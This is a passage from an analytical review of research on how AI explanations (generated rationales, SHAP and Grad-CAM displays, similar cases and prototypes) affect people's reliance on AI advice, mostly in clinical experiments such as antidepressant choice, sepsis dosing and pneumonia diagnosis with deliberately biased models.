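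This is hard to explain under the presence account, but it offers little protection against AI explanations, because a rationale written to match an output will usually fit. The text generator receives the case and the recommendation and produces text connecting them. Like the advisor, it can choose the supporting details. The chart of the psychiatrist's patient contains dozens of facts. A rationale for mirtazapine can mention insomnia and weight loss, and one for a more stimulating drug can mention fatigue and poor concentration. Each would match the facts it mentions. To find the weakness, the psychiatrist would have to notice what the text leaves out, whereas the investors had the company's whole record in front of them.

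In the Eurovision experiment, ChatGPT wrote one explanation for why each song would win and another for why it would lose. Of the 23 participants who commented on the explanations' plausibility, ten called them at least somewhat plausible and only two called them implausible. Few of these people changed their answers, though, so finding a reason plausible was not enough to make them accept the advice.

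The corrupted energy forecasts had a similar problem. The researchers had changed recent consumption figures to values far from normal for the season, which led the forecasting model to produce misleading forecasts. The explanations accurately described which inputs had driven those forecasts, but presented the results as sensible. A faithful explanation can therefore still reassure its reader about a bad prediction.

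### The cost of checking

A person may also accept a reason because checking it isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right.

A simple version of the idea needs three quantities. Let B be the value of a correct answer, p the probability that the AI is right, and q the probability that the person would be right after checking. Checking is then worth any effort that costs less than

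(q − p) × B.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a check always reveals the correct answer. If a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking raises expected earnings by 10 cents. If it earns one cent, checking adds a fifth of a cent, and most people would accept the advice unchecked. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier, but it should make little difference if reading it is as hard as doing the task.

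Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions on 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

A large maze is hard to solve because people have to explore many dead ends, but checking a highlighted route only requires following a line and looking for a wall. As predicted, the highlighted routes reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. They made no detectable difference in the small and medium ones, where they saved people less work.

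The researchers then varied how hard the same route was to check. Some participants got it as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance.

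These experiments are good evidence that effort matters, but they made errors unusually easy to find. Every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas a rationale for prescribing the wrong drug may not contain one.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation can help a person and an AI outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. On this view, it hardly matters whether the explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. A highlighted route through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit in some other way, because the person can see whether the route works.

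To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, already knowing the results. It would be more convincing if someone who didn't know the results had done the sorting.

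A prognosis, unlike a path through a maze, can't be checked right away. Suppose the psychiatrist's software predicts that her patient will relapse within a year, because the patient has had two earlier episodes and still sleeps badly. She can quickly confirm both facts in the chart. But many patients with the same history stay well, so confirming the facts doesn't tell her whether the prediction is right. She may have to wait a year to find out.

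In the formula, q is barely higher than p, so checking is worth little however much she cares about the answer. It still has some value, because she might discover that the earlier episodes belong to another patient's record. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree. But if the facts are correct and the software has given them too much weight, she can't quickly tell that from the explanation.

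### The feeling of understanding

People tend to overestimate how well they understand a device or process, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people, for example, think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. An AI explanation could produce the same illusion. A psychiatrist who has read a clear paragraph about sleep and weight may feel she understands the recommendation, and so see no need to look further.

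Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, with 40 people in moderated sessions and another 107 online, none of them technical experts. Participants explored feature attributions for individual predictions and rated how well they understood the AI. Their ratings fell after the researchers tested their understanding.

So the explanations had left people thinking they knew more than they did. That doesn't show that overestimating their knowledge makes people accept wrong advice. To show that, an experiment would have to correct the overestimate for some participants, by asking them to explain the AI's reasoning before they decide, and then compare how much wrong advice each group accepts. Even if those participants accepted less, the reason might be that the exercise made them read more carefully.

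### How much people read

A person has to read a reason, at least roughly, before she can compare it with the facts or feel that she understands it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that many people barely read the reasons an AI gives. They analyzed data from 283 online participants, who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer.

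In one round, the researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong option. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion.

The 87% figure makes people look more careless than they are. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. They took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them. The cost-benefit account predicts this, because people have more reason to read an explanation when it might change their decision.

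Explanations also seemed to have the most influence when participants disagreed with the AI. Among people with no experience of AI, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were about 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as without one, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, a 6.5-fold increase would raise a 35% chance of switching to about 78%. For people with experience of AI, the estimates imply a ratio of only about 1.8.

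Participants without AI experience who saw written explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. They were open to persuasion but could hardly tell good advice from bad. They also switched more often than participants who saw no explanation, but the written explanations came from a later round of the study that used a different AI, so the text may not account for all of the extra switching.

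People read explanations only briefly when the AI confirms what they already think, which suggests that an explanation's fit and a feeling of understanding have little influence in those cases. Brief reading is more consistent with people saving effort or responding to the presence of an explanation. When the AI disagrees, people read for longer, and any of these four causes could contribute.

### Telling the causes apart

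One way to test whether a reason persuades because it is present or because it fits the case is to swap it for another. Suppose the psychiatrist's screen recommends mirtazapine but shows a rationale written for another patient, with symptoms her patient doesn't have. She should be less likely to prescribe the drug than with the original rationale if fit matters, but just as likely if only the presence of a reason matters.

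Barron and Fries similarly replaced well-fitting details with random ones, and investors noticed. The maze experiments are also evidence against the mere presence of a reason as a general cause, since people accepted no more wrong answers with written directions than with a suggestion alone. Presence may still matter when a decision seems trivial or people are hardly reading, as with the small favour at the photocopier.

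A researcher could test whether the psychiatrist leaves an explanation unchecked because it fits or because checking takes effort. The text would stay the same, but the evidence would be easier to reach, for instance through links from each claim to the relevant page of the chart. If effort is the obstacle, the psychiatrist should catch more errors with the links, but if she stops looking once the explanation fits, she won't use them.

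The causes also overlap. Comparing an explanation with the facts in view is an easy check, and people do it instead of the harder work of looking for facts the explanation omits. A good fit with the visible facts may also give people the feeling that they understand.

A persuasive reason can make checking seem less worthwhile without making the advice any more likely to be right. Suppose the psychiatrist thinks the software is right 80% of the time, and a well-fitting paragraph raises her estimate to 90% for this patient. If a check would always reveal the truth, then by the formula the benefit she expects from checking falls from 20% of B to 10%.

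Professionals have more at stake than people solving mazes for a few cents, so they should be more willing to check, but this only helps if checking can reveal the answer. Early results from MIT Solve are consistent with this: rationales increased compliance only with rejections on subjective criteria, which are hard to check.

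## Highlighted features and image regions

A paragraph defending mirtazapine gives a psychiatrist a complete argument. A feature attribution gives her only a few labelled bars, and a highlighted scan gives a radiologist only a patch of colour. Both have to add their own reasoning before they can use the display to justify a decision.

Professionals can learn more from an attribution than from a generated paragraph in one respect. The software computes the attribution from the model, so the display may show when the model relies on something irrelevant. The evidence on whether professionals notice is better than it is for written explanations, because the participants in the main experiments were working clinicians.

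### How the displays are made

SHAP, a widely used method for data in tables, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from a joint effort among the contributors. In SHAP, the contributors are the features, and the gain is the difference between the model's prediction for this patient and its average prediction.

Suppose the psychiatrist's software predicts the chance that a patient will still be taking mirtazapine after three months. The average prediction is 50%. Given only the patient's insomnia, the model predicts 60%, given only the weight loss 55%, and given both 75%. (To leave a feature out, the software averages over the values that other patients have for it.)

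Insomnia adds 10 points if the software includes it before weight loss and 20 if it includes it after, so its bar shows the average, 15. Weight loss adds 5 points if included first and 15 if included second, so its bar shows 10. The two bars add up to the 25-point difference between 50% and 75%.

For any number of features n, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

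The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's prediction given only the features in S, so the second bracket is what feature i adds to that prediction. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half. With 20 features, calculating each feature's value requires more than half a million sets, so the software usually estimates it.

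The bars don't show how features combine. A different model might predict 65% from insomnia alone, 60% from weight loss alone and 75% from both, and its bars would also be 15 and 10. Suppose the psychiatrist learns that her patient was dieting, so she wants to disregard the weight loss. Her model's prediction would drop to 60%, but the other model's would drop only to 65%, so she can't tell from the bars how much of the case for the drug is left.

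For images, a common method is Grad-CAM, which works on convolutional networks. These networks search an image for many visual patterns. Their last convolutional layer holds one coarse grid per pattern, often only 7 by 7 cells, recording where the pattern appeared. For a chest X-ray, for example, Grad-CAM calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if the values in a grid rose slightly, and uses the average change as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero, stretches the result over the X-ray and colours it. The bright areas show where patterns that raise the pneumonia score appeared, but not what those patterns were.

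### From a highlighted region to a reason

One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described a heatmap as showing "where AI is suspicious". Some others also wanted to know why the AI had reached its conclusion.

Bar charts of feature importance have the same limit. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, lists urine output during the operation among the features that SHAP has identified as important for predicting complications. A surgeon might see low urine output as an early sign of kidney damage or as a result of low blood pressure. Those call for different responses, but the bar would be the same length in both cases. The review warns that such explanations approximate the model and don't describe causes.

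*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs, includes an example of an expert supplying the link between a highlighted region and a diagnosis. For one photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, which the AI identified correctly, participants who saw explanations improved more than those who saw only the prediction. A specialist on the research team suggested that the highlighting had drawn attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome.

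That may well be how it helped, but the map only emphasised the eye region. People with Noonan syndrome often have widely spaced eyes and drooping eyelids too. The specialist used their own training to pick out the slant.

The same habit can make a bad model look good. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* notes that heatmaps can highlight surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts that happened to accompany disease in the training data. If a doctor has circled a suspicious mole in ink and the heatmap highlights both the mole and the ink, a dermatologist would naturally assume that the model had responded to the mole.

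### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice when a heatmap reveals a fault. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. After two cases without AI, they saw six with a model's predictions. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

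A reasonably accurate model made the predictions in three of the six cases, and models that the researchers had deliberately biased made them in the other three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, this model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team had thought the fault was obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the predictions.

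Without AI, clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points on their own and by 9.1 points with heatmaps.

The heatmaps therefore seem to have recovered about two points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the data don't rule out a useful benefit. Even at the favourable end of that range, clinicians would still have lost about four points when using models whose heatmaps pointed to the wrong part of the X-ray. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model could easily be chance, since the intervals around the two gains (0.5 to 5.2 points without heatmaps and 2.0 to 6.9 with them) overlap a good deal.

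Most of the damage here came from the predictions, and the heatmaps failed to prevent it. There is no sign that the heatmaps added to it, unlike the written explanations in the Wuhan experiment, which made wrong advice more damaging.

One possible reason is that many clinicians didn't know what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants were unaware that models could be systematically biased. Some may also have taken the highlighted bones as a sensible clue, because thin bones suggest a frail, elderly patient, and such patients get pneumonia more often. The accuracy figures don't show whether a clinician reasoned this way or ignored the heatmap.

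### Choosing an antidepressant

The experiment by Jacobs and colleagues came closer to comparing a bare list of features with an explanation that links those features to the recommendation. Of its 220 clinicians, 195 worked in psychiatry, and they had typically prescribed antidepressants for about ten years. Each chose a drug for 17 invented patients, five without advice and 12 with recommendations that the researchers had written to look like a model's output. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

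Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some with a placebo explanation stating only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Others came with four highlighted facts from the patient's history. The rest came with prescribing rules that linked such facts to drugs, for example by favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

Five experts had scored every drug for every patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a poor one (0). Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. With advice, they averaged:

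| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Highlighted facts | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians made significantly worse choices when given wrong advice with highlighted facts than when given no advice. Wrong advice with no explanation also lowered their scores, to 0.298, and the further drop to 0.262 with highlighted facts is small enough to be chance. In this experiment, highlighted facts didn't protect clinicians from bad advice, but the results don't establish that they made its effect worse.

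If clinicians check more carefully when they have to work out why a fact matters, they should have resisted wrong advice better with the highlighted facts than with the prescribing rules. Instead, they did better with the rules, although this difference wasn't significant either. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the highlighted facts contained too little information. The word "insomnia" on its own is true, but it doesn't give the psychiatrist a rule she can disagree with.

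The placebo results fit the doubts above about whether merely giving a reason persuades people. When the advice was wrong, an empty explanation made no detectable difference to these professionals.

Correct advice barely helped the clinicians, however they received it. The simulated model would have scored 0.667 by itself, but clinicians with its advice averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored alone. Explanations can have little effect when people mostly disregard the advice, so an effect would have been hard to detect in this study. The experts who set the scores all came from the northeastern United States, and some of the apparent errors may have been legitimate differences in practice.

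### Doses and risk estimates

Other experiments measured how far professionals moved towards the advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors set hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The doctors saw the patient's data in every case, and in some cases they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or those doses with an explanation.

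The AI had sorted past patients into 750 groups and attached a suggested dose to each group. Its explanation listed the five features on which the current patient was closest to her group's average, and did not use SHAP values. The list helped explain why the AI had put her in that group, but not why the dose suited the group. Several doctors said the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible.

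Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion along with the patient's data prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw only the data. When doctors also saw a list of features explaining the suggestion, the difference was 85 ml an hour. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same to two decimal places with and without the explanation. The suggestion clearly influenced the doctors, but the list of features had no detectable additional effect.

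The doctors spent about the same time on each case, 83 seconds with the explanation and 79 with the suggestion alone, so there is no sign that the explanation prompted much extra checking. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely. Because nobody knows the best dose for these patients, the experiment can't show whether any doctor changed to a better one.

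Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found a much larger effect. They recruited health workers online and analysed the answers of 28, including 20 nurses and five doctors. For each of two patients, participants estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw the AI's prediction that the patient would have one, and estimated again. For one patient, the display also coloured the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and summarised them in writing.

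The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is

|final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The median weight was 0 without an explanation and 0.31 with one. A nurse who first estimated a 40% chance of a heart attack, and then gave a weight of 0.31 to a prediction that there was one (100%), would end up at about 59%.

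The difference was statistically clear, but it is weak evidence about participants' judgment. The AI was right about every patient, so a display that makes people accept any advice would have produced the same result. The written summary may also have helped persuade participants. Their confidence and stated trust in the system didn't differ detectably between the two displays, and many were dissatisfied with the explanation even though it had influenced them.

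The two experiments may disagree because an explanation could add more influence in one than in the other. The intensive-care doctors already changed their decisions a good deal when they saw the suggestion alone. Panigutti's participants mostly ignored the bare prediction, perhaps because "heart attack" with no probability gave them little to work with. Neither experiment is evidence that highlighting helps professionals tell good advice from bad.

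### Where doctors look

A later experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), recorded both what doctors looked at and what they decided. It took place in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of the 38 intensive-care doctors assessed six patients, chose doses, saw an AI's recommendation and then chose again. For two of the patients, the researchers had made the recommended doses dangerously high or low.

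The doctors said they would stop the AI from automatically giving 83% of the unsafe doses it recommended and 29% of the safe ones. They either said they would stop the AI or asked for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe doses. Those are good results, though the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and the doctors had already committed to doses of their own.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the usable eye-tracking data, which came from 19 of the doctors. The screen showed four explanations at once: a ranking of the five most important features, a sentence comparing the recommended doses with the alternatives, a predicted change in the risk of death, and three influential cases from the training data.

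Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 when it was safe. Most of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. That increase could be chance, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to settle the question.

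A more basic problem is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. A doctor who studied them to find out why the AI recommended a dangerous dose would have found nothing specific to that dose. The experiment can suggest whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, but not whether an explanation with a visible flaw would help them. It also can't isolate the effect of the feature ranking, because all four explanations were on the screen together.

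Festor and colleagues also found that doctors didn't look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The doctors had just examined the patient and may have remembered the figures. They most likely rejected dangerous doses because these were far from their own, without needing to investigate the AI's reasons.

### What newer work adds

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image-reading AI. Heatmaps and similar displays often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions and on automation bias was less clear. In one of the studies, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's advice, and 88.5% accurate with both the advice and a heatmap. Almost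 all of the gain came from the advice, much as with Jabbour's standard model.

Other results are weaker evidence for heatmaps than they appear. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and that they read the scans about 25% faster. But they had already read every scan once without the heatmaps, which may explain part of both improvements.

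A more promising idea is to tell clinicians what a bad heatmap looks like. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* describes a system for diagnosing a type of breast tumour. Its developers advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the edge of the tumour. This gives radiologists something specific to check in seconds, like looking for the wall in the maze experiment. The study compared radiologists with and without the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the warning contributed. Such a rule would also miss errors where the heatmap focuses on the right area but the model misinterprets it.

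Newer work has also asked health professionals what they want from explanations. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a scoping review, found that they mainly want to validate predictions and guide decisions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and their colleagues preferred SHAP's bar charts to two alternatives, partly because the charts were quick to read. That is convenient on a busy ward, but a quick look is a poor way to validate a prediction.

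This evidence all comes from healthcare and does not overturn the older findings. Highlighting could be more useful to a loan officer or a benefits official, because the law may forbid them to consider certain features. If the display shows that the model used a borrower's sex, the loan officer can identify a fault without knowing why that feature mattered. Participants who acted as lenders in Chan's experiment did respond to such information, but lenders may respond differently at work.

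### Building the argument oneself

A list of features does not explain why insomnia favours mirtazapine, so the psychiatrist has to work that out. Doing so could make her more careful. For example, recalling that the drug is sedating might remind her that this patient drives a night bus. But she could also trust the resulting justification because she came up with it herself. She would have no reason to suspect the software's influence, since the software never stated the argument.

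Researchers have measured only indirectly whether highlights prompt extra scrutiny, through time, gaze and final decisions, and have found little sign that they do. The intensive-care doctors took about as long with the list of features as without it, and Jabbour's participants lost much of their accuracy when they used models with visibly misplaced heatmaps.

None of these experiments reports a measure of ownership. To measure it, researchers could repeat the pneumonia experiment and ask clinicians to write a sentence on why the highlighted area supports the diagnosis. Some might write that the colours are outside the lungs, which would show that they had checked the display. Others might write that thin bones suggest frailty, which raises the risk of pneumonia, and so argue for the diagnosis of a model that was only estimating age. The researchers could then ask each clinician whether the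 reason was their own or the AI's, and compare the sentences with those of clinicians who never saw a heatmap.

So far there are only scattered remarks on this. One nurse in the study by Panigutti and colleagues described doctors who were keen to send patients home when the nurses disagreed. She thought a tool like this could help nurses "to justify their reasons for keeping a patient in hospital". In her example, the nurses already have their reasons, and the highlighted diagnoses would support them.

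## Similar cases and prototypes

If the psychiatrist's software shows earlier patients instead of bars, she can see how patients like hers fared. She may find that similar cases often turned out differently from the prediction, which bars can't show. Whether she finds this depends on how the software picks the cases.

### How software finds a similar case

The software represents each case as a vector, which is a list of numbers. For a patient record these can be the recorded features, and for an image they are usually values from a late layer of the network. The software then calculates the distance between the new case and each stored one, often as

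d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

and displays the nearest cases with their outcomes. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, for example, describes a tool that finds the ten most similar people and shows how their cognitive scores changed over up to six years.

Suppose the psychiatrist's software predicts that her patient will recover on mirtazapine. The patient scores 8 out of 10 for sleep problems and has lost 6 kg. The archive holds eight broadly similar patients who took the drug:

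| Patient | Sleep problems | Weight lost | Distance | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 kg | 1.0 | No |
| B | 7 | 7 kg | 1.4 | Yes |
| C | 9 | 8 kg | 2.2 | No |
| D | 6 | 4 kg | 2.8 | Yes |
| E | 8 | 9 kg | 3.0 | No |
| F | 5 | 7 kg | 3.2 | Yes |
| G | 5 | 4 kg | 3.6 | Yes |
| H | 4 | 6 kg | 4.0 | Yes |

Three of the five nearest patients did not recover. If the software shows the five nearest regardless of outcome, the psychiatrist sees this and has a reason to hesitate. If it shows only the five nearest whose outcomes match the prediction, she sees B, D, F, G and H, who all recovered. Everything on that screen is true, but it would have shown five recoveries no matter how many similar patients had not recovered.

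The three failures don't prove the prediction wrong. Even if 60% of such patients recover, there is about a 32% chance that at least three of five randomly chosen patients won't.

The result also depends on how the software measures similarity. If it recorded weight in pounds, differences in weight would count for 2.2 times as much. The five nearest patients would then be A, B, F, H and C, three of whom recovered. Designers can rescale the features so that the choice of units doesn't affect the result, but they still have to decide how much each feature should count.

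A network may treat two images as similar even when they look quite different to a person. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a network on both the correct labels and people's judgments of which images look alike. Lay people who saw the examples this network treated as most similar identified pneumonia on chest X-rays with 79.1% accuracy, 15.3% higher than with examples from an ordinary network. Having a second model pick the similar images would be easier, but Liu and colleagues call that persuasion, because the examples would have nothing to do with how the first model reached its prediction.

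### Prototypes and counterfactuals

A prototype is a typical example of a class. If the psychiatrist saw a typical patient who recovered on mirtazapine, she might notice that her own patient is quite different, but she would learn nothing about A, C and E.

Some networks use prototypes to make the prediction itself. ProtoPNet compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and adds up the weighted similarities, so the comparisons displayed are part of the computation. Designers can also show dissimilar examples. *FunnyNodules* (2025), which presents a dataset for testing explanations of lung-nodule diagnoses, describes contrastive prototypes, the examples that the model places furthest from the current case. These examples suggest what would change the model's diagnosis.

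A counterfactual explanation shows a changed version of the case that would get a different prediction. For example, the software might show that it would have predicted no recovery if the patient had lost only 2 kg. This helps a psychiatrist who knows that the patient was dieting, because it shows that the prediction depends on a fact she distrusts. But the patient who lost only 2 kg is hypothetical, so the explanation provides no evidence about how real patients fared.

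In an experiment reported in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied on the AI significantly more when they saw a counterfactual with a range of values than when they saw no explanation. Counterfactuals with a single value had no statistically clear effect on reliance.

### Typical cases against highlighted regions

A team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared prototypes with highlighted regions in an online experiment in 2022. The 220 participants were doctors practising in the United States: 132 radiologists and 88 specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training, with a median of three years in practice.

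Each doctor read eight chest X-rays. After viewing an X-ray and a short clinical note, the doctor saw advice from a supposed AI and could accept, edit or reject it. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, and its stated confidence was between 65% and 94%. Half the design used "local" explanations, boxes drawn around the important regions. The other half used "global" explanations, which placed the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis and stated that the AI had found the two similar. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds by hand.

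| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The 7.5-point difference with right advice and the overall time saved with boxes were statistically reliable, but the 2.5-point difference with wrong advice was not. Only 429 readings had wrong advice, so that difference is uncertain by roughly eight points either way, and typical cases could have protected doctors a good deal or not at all.

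Doctors who saw boxes also came to agree with the AI's advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers interpret as reliance without verification. Some of this fast agreement may instead have been fast checking, as with the highlighted routes through the mazes. The boxes helped most with a rib fracture (64% against 46%) and a hiatus hernia (97% against 80%), both of which a doctor can confirm by looking where the box points. When the advice was wrong, however, the quicker decisions brought no detectable gain in accuracy.

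The result depended on expertise. When the advice was right, radiologists did reliably better with boxes only if the AI's stated confidence was low, while the other doctors did so only if it was high. The type of explanation did not detectably affect how useful doctors found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so they may not have noticed that it influenced them.

No group saw the advice alone, so the experiment can't show whether the boxes improved on advice without an explanation or the typical cases made doctors doubt good advice. The typical case also always had the diagnosis that the AI was recommending, so this form of example could never show disagreement.

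### Neighbours that expose the AI's mistakes

Chen, Liao and colleagues tested the more revealing kind of display in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). Their 26 participants were mostly engineers, data scientists and researchers, and none were experts in the tasks. Half used a short profile to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography.

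Participants first answered 16 questions alone. They then answered the same questions while thinking aloud, this time with predictions from an AI that was right on ten and wrong on six. Eight of the predictions came with a feature attribution, and the other eight came with the two nearest training cases, chosen regardless of label and shown with both the true answer and the AI's prediction for each.

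| | Alone | With features | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With similar cases, participants scored higher than they did unaided and higher than the AI's 62.5%. When the AI was wrong, feature attributions lowered accuracy compared with working alone, though this effect was clear for professions and less certain for income. Similar cases had no detectable effect in that situation.

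The recordings suggest why. Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of intuition that people used to override the AI. Some had a strong sense of the outcome, like the participant who dismissed a prediction because truck drivers can earn a lot. Others drew on their knowledge of particular features. One objected that the AI had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct". People could also learn about features from the similar cases. A participant who had been leaning towards "psychologist" recognised an organisation in a similar biography as related to teaching, and switched to "teacher".

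The remaining kind was intuition about the AI's limits, and the AI's errors on both neighbours were an unusually clear sign that its advice was wrong. According to the published counts, the AI had misjudged both neighbours in 23 of the 78 decisions where its advice was wrong, and in none of the 130 where its advice was right. Participants reached the right answer in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55 with wrong advice.

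Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing the AI's record on similar cases. An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin is consistent with this. It found no advantage for examples over features, but Chen and colleagues point out that it used only examples the model had classified correctly, so the warning could never appear.

These numbers come from a small exploratory study, and a warning that never misfired in 130 decisions would probably misfire in a larger sample. The comparison with unaided work is also flawed because it measures the advice and the explanation together. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) acknowledges the same flaw in a similar design that used AI models instead of people. The comparison between feature attributions and similar cases avoids that problem. Participants' preferences were a poor guide to their performance, since 7 of the 11 who preferred feature attributions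 did better with similar cases.

### Experiments with health professionals

Ud Din and colleagues concluded that example-based methods had the most consistently positive results in their review of medical imaging, but only 11 of the 51 studies used such methods. The strongest of the 11 had 118 participants who weren't medical experts, and the review reports that study's results for understanding, trust and satisfaction, not for diagnoses.

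The review also describes a test of showing similar cases to orthopaedists as a significant success, but the original study doesn't support this. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 16 orthopaedists to look for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. After each first diagnosis, the doctor saw three similar X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, some matching the doctor's and some not. The AI did not give a diagnosis.

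Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. A split that uneven would occur about one time in five if the changes were random. The results are compatible with a modest benefit, and they show that doctors who have already committed to a diagnosis rarely change it because of a few similar cases.

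The evidence on image search is more hopeful. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, trainee radiologists diagnosed lung diseases with 35.7% accuracy without a tool for finding similar scans and 53.6% with it, though this difference wasn't significant either. The study cites an earlier test of the same tool in which residents' accuracy rose significantly, from 18.4% to 33.6%. But those residents couldn't consult any other source when they worked without the tool, so the test probably overstated how much the tool would help in a hospital with textbooks and colleagues.

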